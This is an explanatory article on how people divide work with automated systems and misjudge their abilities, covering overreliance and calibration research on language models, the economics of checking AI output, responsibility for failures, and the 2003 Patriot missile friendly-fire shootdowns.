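# Misjudged AI abilities and the division of responsibility between people and machines

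## How people divide work with a machine, and what can go wrong

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people and machines share work. The field developed around factories, power stations and aircraft cockpits, and it now also covers AI systems that write software, search case law or read medical scans. Its cases usually involve an operator, who uses or supervises the tool while it works; a developer, the organisation that builds it; and a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. When a hospital buys a diagnostic program for its doctors, the software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the doctors are the operators.

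A role allocation is a division of tasks, checks and final decisions between people and a machine. The allocation on paper often differs from the one in practice. Hospital policy may require a doctor to review every scan, but if the doctor has hundreds of scans to get through and the program is nearly always right, the program ends up making most of the diagnoses, even if nobody decided that it should.

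When a machine takes over one task, the rest of the job changes too, because the people and the machine depend on each other in new ways. Someone now has to know what the machine is doing, notice when it has gone wrong, and pick up the work from wherever it stopped. Engineers long hoped that the rest of the job would stay the same, a hope that *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) counts as a myth.

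### Beliefs about the tool

An operator's mental model is a working picture of what a tool can do, and when and how it fails. It may come from training, a manual, an advertisement, or a few weeks in which nothing went wrong. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, doubted that people and AI together would outperform either alone unless the people could understand and predict the system's behaviour. Part of that understanding is calibration, meaning how closely a person's confidence in a tool matches how often it is right. Someone who expects a tool to be right 99 times in 100 is poorly calibrated if it is right only 90 times.

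Operators who overestimate a machine's abilities tend to overrely on it, accepting outputs or actions they should have checked or refused. Those who underestimate it tend to underrely on it, ignoring or redoing work they would have done better to use. Experiments often define overreliance more narrowly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines it as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction. By that definition, an operator who accepts a correct answer without checking it has not overrelied, though the same habit will lead them to accept the next wrong answer.

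The standard vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which separated four things people do with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew, trusting it, did not step in. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

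False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. It will sound falsely about ten times for each real fault. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will still miss the real fault when it comes.

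Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. An operator's overreliance is therefore hard to treat as a purely personal failing, because someone else may have designed a job that made it likely.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system missed something. Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance, along with a false belief about the system's accuracy and a shortage of time.

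Researchers disagree about whether to call AI a "teammate", because the word may shape people's mental model of the machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that it suggests more than designers can deliver and may mislead users. The National Academies committee kept the word, though it conceded that current systems fall well short of a good teammate. It thought the comparison useful for spelling out what a system would have to do to become one, and denied that it implies equal authority or responsibility.

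### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to the person left in charge of a machine that mostly runs itself. It draws mainly on industrial process plants, where operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures on target. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

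Taking over is hard because skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may be no better than a beginner. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running, because something has usually gone wrong already. And an operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has to act without first learning what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

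Watching the machine is hard for a different reason. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an attentive operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

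The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. These measures are incomplete because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

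How much of the problem lies in human nature is unsettled. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, cited a 1951 National Research Council report when she told a conference that "human operators are poor monitors", according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led review, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) read the same report as a finding about *passive* monitoring only. They attribute some of the failure to displays and tasks that fit people badly, which designers can change. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Pritchett also stressed that technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically deal with them as routine work. That is hard to reconcile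 with the idea that people are simply bad at noticing trouble.

The operators Bainbridge described waited for rare events. A lawyer or programmer who reads AI output all day may meet an error every few pages, so boredom is less of an obstacle to catching errors, and the main obstacle is the effort of checking.

### When checking pays

That price can go into a simple formula. Let p be the tool's accuracy, L the cost of an error that slips through, and c the cost of one check. An unchecked item costs (1 − p) × L on average, so checking pays when

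c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose a user has 1,000 items to process. Checking an item takes 5 minutes, and each missed error wastes 200 minutes later. The tool is right 90% of the time, but the user believes it is right 99% of the time.

| | What the user believes (99%) | What is true (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per unchecked item | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Errors in 1,000 items | about 10 | about 100 |
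| Loss if nobody checks | 2,000 minutes | 20,000 minutes |
| Cost of checking everything | 5,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Cheaper choice | skip the checks | check everything |

The user compares an expected loss of 2 minutes from skipping the check with the 5 minutes it takes, and sensibly skips it. But the user is wrong to believe the tool is 99% accurate, and loses 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours, as a result. A false belief about accuracy causes a loss only when it falls on the opposite side of the break-even point, here 97.5%, from the true accuracy. A user who believed 96% would also be wrong about the tool, but would check everything and lose nothing by the error. Underreliance can also waste time. If the tool really were 99% accurate and the user believed 90%, checking everything would waste about 3,000 minutes.

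A belief like this can last a long time because a user who never checks the tool's work rarely sees evidence against it. Checking thirty random items would take two and a half hours, and if the tool is 90% accurate, the chance of finding no errors is only about 4%.

The example assumes that a check catches every error and that fixing an error takes no extra time. If checks catch only half the errors, checking everything takes 5,000 minutes, and the fifty errors that still get through take another 10,000. The total of 15,000 minutes is more than the table shows, but less than the 20,000 without any checking. If checks catch fewer than a quarter of the errors, checking takes more time than it saves.

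The formula also doesn't specify whose loss L is. Suppose the user bears only 30 of the 200 minutes, and colleagues or customers bear the rest. Then even a perfectly calibrated user expects to lose only 3 minutes per item by skipping a 5-minute check, and so skips it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap between worker and employer more fully. In the model, a worker chooses how often to delegate to the AI and how hard to verify, and verification catches only some errors. Small differences in workers' ability to catch errors can abruptly switch their best choice from careful checking to none. Some workers who choose rationally, with accurate beliefs, leave their employer worse off than before the AI arrived.

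False beliefs make this worse. In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues' model, the AI's true accuracy was 65%. When workers believed it was 70%, the range of workers whose use of AI harmed the employer grew. When they believed it was 60%, that range shrank, but so did the range of workers whose use of AI helped. These results come from a model whose parameters the researchers chose, but they do show that correcting a user's belief may not be enough if someone else bears the consequences of the errors.

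Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh effort against benefit when deciding how much to rely on an AI. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, where they saved real effort. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and people also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. These results suggest that overreliance is not inevitable, though they may not apply to settings such as hospitals. They also do not rule out a further cause that many psychologists have proposed, mental shortcuts that people do not control.

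*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps with little human input), applies the same reasoning to code review. It describes a reviewer who skims an agent's code change as weighing the effort of a careful review against its benefit. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. Accountability encourages more careful review. RAND describes a study of clinical decision software in which participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

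### Who acts, who can stop it, who is liable and who gets blamed

After a failure, people argue about who was responsible, but they are often arguing about different things. This can happen when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic program and a patient is harmed.

The program performed the task of producing the recommendation. Building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Porter, Ryan and colleagues accept in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that an AI system can have tasks and can cause harm. They deny that it can have duties or owe damages, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. They see talk of transferring moral responsibility to the machine as a way for people and companies to shed their own.

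The doctor had formal authority to stop the program but may not have had meaningful control over it. A NATO working group, which the National Academies committee cites, held that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A doctor with two minutes per patient may be free to overrule the program but not have time to discover that it is wrong.

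Legal liability depends on the law that applies. In a negligence claim in a common-law country, a court asks whether the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and whether the harm falls within the scope of the duty. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having contributed to the harm. In aviation, US regulations make the pilot in command, even a remote one, responsible for the flight however much of it the automation handles. As Pritchett put it, a pilot can delegate authority to the automation but not responsibility for a safe outcome. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch and point out that it creates extra work, because whoever is responsible for the result has to monitor whatever produces it.

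Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions. Respondents assigned the task and the authority more to human agents than to AI agents doing the same job, but assigned blame and liability about equally to both. Blame can also fall on the person closest to a system, even if that person had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

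Apart from liability and blame, responsibility can mean being the person who should have done or prevented something. It is only fair to hold someone to this if they could have done so. Porter and colleagues therefore ask that a role be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A role that requires a driver to take over an automated car instantly is not achievable. *What's my role?* (2024) lists simpler problems, in which responsibilities are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. RAND recommends naming one human owner, "not a committee", for each AI system. This deals with unassigned roles but does not make the owner's role achievable. An owner with no means of control could easily become another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

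When a tool fails, it helps to ask first whether the operator's belief about it came from the developer's claims, the deployer's training or a run of good luck. The next questions are what role the operator had on paper, and whether a person could have performed it with the time, information and practice available. The last are whom courts, employers and the public held responsible, and what anyone corrected afterwards.

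## Why people misjudge what a language model can do

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its limits are hard to see because it writes fluently on almost any subject, including those it usually gets wrong. Most users judge its abilities by the wording of its answers, a few earlier successes, or what they have read about AI.

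### Judging an answer by its wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For each answer, the researchers also computed the model's confidence, a number users don't normally see, from its internal probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three.

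The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates, which they call human confidence, with the model's confidence and with the truth. Their main measure was expected calibration error. It sorts the N estimates into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

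ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose a participant gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers was much less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the calibration error was about 0.29 both for people who rated their own knowledge above 50% and for those who rated it below.

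Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they do on more ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a wide spread of easy and hard questions should have made that easier.

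A second experiment varied the length of the explanations, and longer ones made people more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text didn't help participants spot errors, so they seem to have taken length as a sign of quality.

Wording about certainty also affected people's ratings, which were lowest for explanations that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In those ratings, the calibration error was smaller and people had less trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own final answers got no more accurate, however, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they now doubted. A user who can look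 things up would at least know which answers to check.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model with a fairly good internal estimate of its own accuracy would produce such assured explanations. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

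Newer models are more accurate than these three older ones, but their confidence is still too high on average, at least when researchers ask for it as a number instead of measuring internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, with a wider gap on harder questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models tested, but its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10 points on one benchmark. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated. The wording remedy therefore depends on a confidence estimate that is often too high, and users can't be relied on to notice. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who saw inflated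 confidence figures recognised them as inflated.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a newer model, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has also since retired. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

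In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them on the last question. The assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%, on a question chosen because the participant was unsure of it. Across the experiments with feedback, people followed the assistants that had been accurate 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about which assistant to trust. Most people ask a model about things they don't know, and many never get the correct answer afterwards.

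### Expecting a machine to fail as a person would

A person who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly add. Teachers and employers routinely make this kind of inference, and it mostly works for people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what happens when people apply it to language models.

A better model can produce worse results if it leads people to use it for tasks it can't do. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first fail at everything else will give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus. The second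 model will then make more mistakes in use.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. A respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate. The revisions people did make followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

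Some of these inferences were badly wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer to a question about consumption and saving raised their estimate for a simple sum, but Llama-2, Meta's model at the time, got it wrong. Llama-2 also correctly tracked the positions of players on a football team in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their right and wrong answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 scored best when trusting a wrong answer counted as much as distrusting a right one, and worst when it counted 99 times as much. The second result is the paper's best known, but the margin is small, 0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. At that setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and the scores imply that people would have given either model slightly more than a 60% chance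 of getting them right. The beliefs in this comparison were also predictions from the small model, not new answers collected from people. The result supports the claim that people can't foresee where a strong model will fail, but it is weaker evidence that they foresee a strong model's failures less well than a weak model's.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for a language model. Most of the specific failures of 2024 have disappeared, but models' abilities are still uneven. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), models now beat human baselines on PhD-level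 science questions but still fail at reading analog clocks.

It is less clear how much such surprises change what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks would put people off a tool more than errors on hard ones. The amount participants would pay for the tool didn't differ significantly, though the kind of error did affect how well they expected it to perform.

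### Does humanlike language mislead?

Critics often blame inflated beliefs about AI on writing that describes it with words such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates". This is plausible, but few researchers had tested it until recently. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 US participants after exclusions.

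Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that pick what to show people on shopping and video sites. They came in two versions with the same content, one with humanlike language and one without. For example, one version said that models "behave in ways" theory does not predict, while the other said that they "exhibit patterns". The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

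The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", and so can give positive evidence that there is no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which was whether AI would match human teachers.

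To test whether a single reading can change people's minds, the researchers gave another 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers then had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so one reading can shift opinion when its content is strong enough.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that removing words like "thinks" from an article will quickly correct readers' views. It doesn't rule out slow effects from years of such language, or effects too small to detect. It also didn't measure beliefs about how often a current model gets things right, which matter most to someone deciding whether to check its output. Nor did it cover product names, such as those Tesla gave its driver assistance.

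### How a wrong belief changes the work

People decide how carefully to check a tool by how good they think it is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what follows if they are mistaken. In their model a worker has C hours in total and spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project. An AI then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing and correcting the result. The AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. The worker fixes a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

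R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker can see the AI's scale but has to guess α. The worker chooses t based on that guess, but the result depends on the true α.

Take a worker with 100 hours, a setup time of one hour, and an AI that succeeds alone 18% of the time. The formula gives these results:

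| | Review per project | Projects attempted | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 32 |
| Worker correctly believes 18% | 0.85 hours | 54 | 65% | 35 |
| Worker believes the AI is useless | 1.15 hours | 47 | 74% | 34 |
| Worker believes 50% | none | 100 | 18% | 18 |

The worker who believes 50% stops reviewing altogether, expects 50 successes and gets 18, far fewer than with no AI at all.

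A better AI can make this worse, which is the paradox in the title. Suppose the same worker had used an AI of half the scale, which succeeds 9% of the time, and overestimated α by the same factor. The worker would have believed it succeeded 29% of the time, kept reviewing for about 37 minutes per project, and finished about 32 projects. Upgrading to the 18% system cuts that to 18 projects, because the worker's effort falls faster than the AI improves. Qi and Wang prove that output drops like this whenever the overestimate is large enough. With further scaling, the AI eventually becomes good enough to make up for the missing review.

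The result is mathematical and depends on its assumptions, chiefly that people put in less effort when they think the AI is good. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some support for this, citing several studies in which people relied more on systems they believed to be accurate, especially where they had little expertise. People also hand more tasks to AI than they intend to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody had said they would.

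Qi and Wang cite an experiment as evidence that people overestimate AI. In it, unreliable advice reportedly made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The experiment comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

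In one of the studies, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask it for advice. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the only study where participants rated their confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, about two and a half times as high. Capraro rounded this down to "twice" in a summary for the press, in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

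Financial incentives helped a little. In the study that measured confidence, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. They asked for advice less often, and those with AI access got 17% right, compared with 10% without the incentive. Participants without AI access got 33% right with the same incentive.

Because the advice was wrong by design, these studies can't show that AI advice usually lowers accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were mostly right. They also asked people how sure they were of their own answers, not how accurate they thought the AI was, so the link to Qi and Wang's α is indirect. But the studies do show a harm missing from the formula, in which a worker who gets a bad AI output loses only the chance to fix it. In the film questions, people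 with AI attempted more answers and got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

### Beliefs that are too low

People also underrate language models, which is easy to do because the models improve so quickly. Someone who gave up on a model two years ago after it failed at a simple sum remembers it accurately, but few people now use that model. The Decoder notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, have risen from 60% to nearly 100%.

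Some low estimates come from slogans. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, sorts common errors by what is true in each and what people wrongly conclude from it:

| Belief | What is true in it | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Its initial training consists of predicting the next piece of text | Ignoring what further training and tools add |
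| It is the average of the internet | It learns the patterns of a vast body of text | Thinking bland output is unavoidable, when prompts and settings can change it |
| It only repeats its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Treating all its output as copied |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Some products store information outside the model | Trusting it to learn from chats, or assuming nothing is kept |
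| Its safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Assuming the training left its other abilities untouched |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a humanlike mind | Crediting it with beliefs, or dismissing what it can do |

The first three beliefs mostly lead people to underrate a model, while the fourth and sixth can lead them to underrate or overrate it. Lin found related errors in publishers' rules for authors. Some publishers warn that a model has no information from after its training date, but some systems can search for current information. The taxonomy is based on conceptual analysis, so it doesn't show how many people hold each belief or how much harm each belief does.

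Surveys give a rough idea of how slowly opinion changes. Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better than people. The share saying yes had grown only for help with homework, from 26% to 29%. This doesn't prove that people underestimate AI, since a coding test can't show whether AI is better than a person at, say, recommending whom to hire. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to think it reasons better than humans. Experience may have led them to this view, or people who already held it may use AI more.

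People often find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice, so someone who always ignores the advice can keep a low opinion of the AI even after it improves. Qi and Wang add that feedback on an AI's work at one task may be little help in judging its ability at another, and that new models can arrive faster than users learn about the old ones.

In the worked example, wrongly thinking the AI useless reduced output by only one project out of 35. The loss grows as the AI improves. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time on its own, a worker who trusts it gets 90 successes by the same formula, while one who still reviews everything as if it were useless gets 45. However, the formula gives a failed project a value of zero, not a negative value. Where a failure does damage, as a missed tumour would, the extra review could be well worth the lost output.

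## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

In March and April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Much of the Patriot crews' overconfidence in the system came from their formal military training. By contrast, few people who overestimate a language model have had any training in its limits.

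### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which in 2003 was a van where two people ran the engagement. A computer tracks objects in the air and classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that should reply automatically. The crew see the classifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes.

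The crews were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

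The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army left the war convinced that automatic mode worked. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on such automation, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

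### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the incident. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

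The board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This limited what they knew about other aircraft nearby.

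The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. Even a minute is little time to question a headquarters through a relay.

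### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and thought it was heading for the battery itself. Because the reports agreed, operators at all three sites grew more confident. The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, and they killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

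Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false track and there was no missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

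NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a breach of procedure and quotes Central Command's summary that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", wording that fits either account. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, because the person whom the standby rule had put back into the firing sequence misunderstood what the order would do.

### Equipment faults and training faults

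The inquiries agreed that several things had gone wrong but weighted them differently. The British board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Two concerned IFF, and one combined firing doctrine with crew training. The board was most definite about the Tornado's transponder, since a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the shootdown. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Central Command's public statement was narrower. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules.

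The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The first was in identification friend or foe (IFF). The board noted that the encrypted version had already performed badly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was poor sharing of information between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software. The board thought the first two problems extended beyond Patriot. Its main remedy for Patriot itself was to give operators more control, which would mean changing the software, the displays and the training.

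The US Army's board of inquiry was harsher about training, criticising the reliance on "rote drills" instead of "the exercise of high-level judgment" and calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. The board's reports are classified, but *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) quotes some of its conclusions.

According to Hawley's 2007 report, Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army treated success in those routines as readiness for combat. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators were never taught this in training. The Army had also cut training and crew experience after 1991. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot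 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

The Tornado's silent transponder and the broad criteria explain why the computer was wrong, and poor training helps explain why the crew didn't question it. A better transponder may not have helped the F/A-18, because if the battery was firing at a false track, there was no aircraft at that position to answer an IFF signal.

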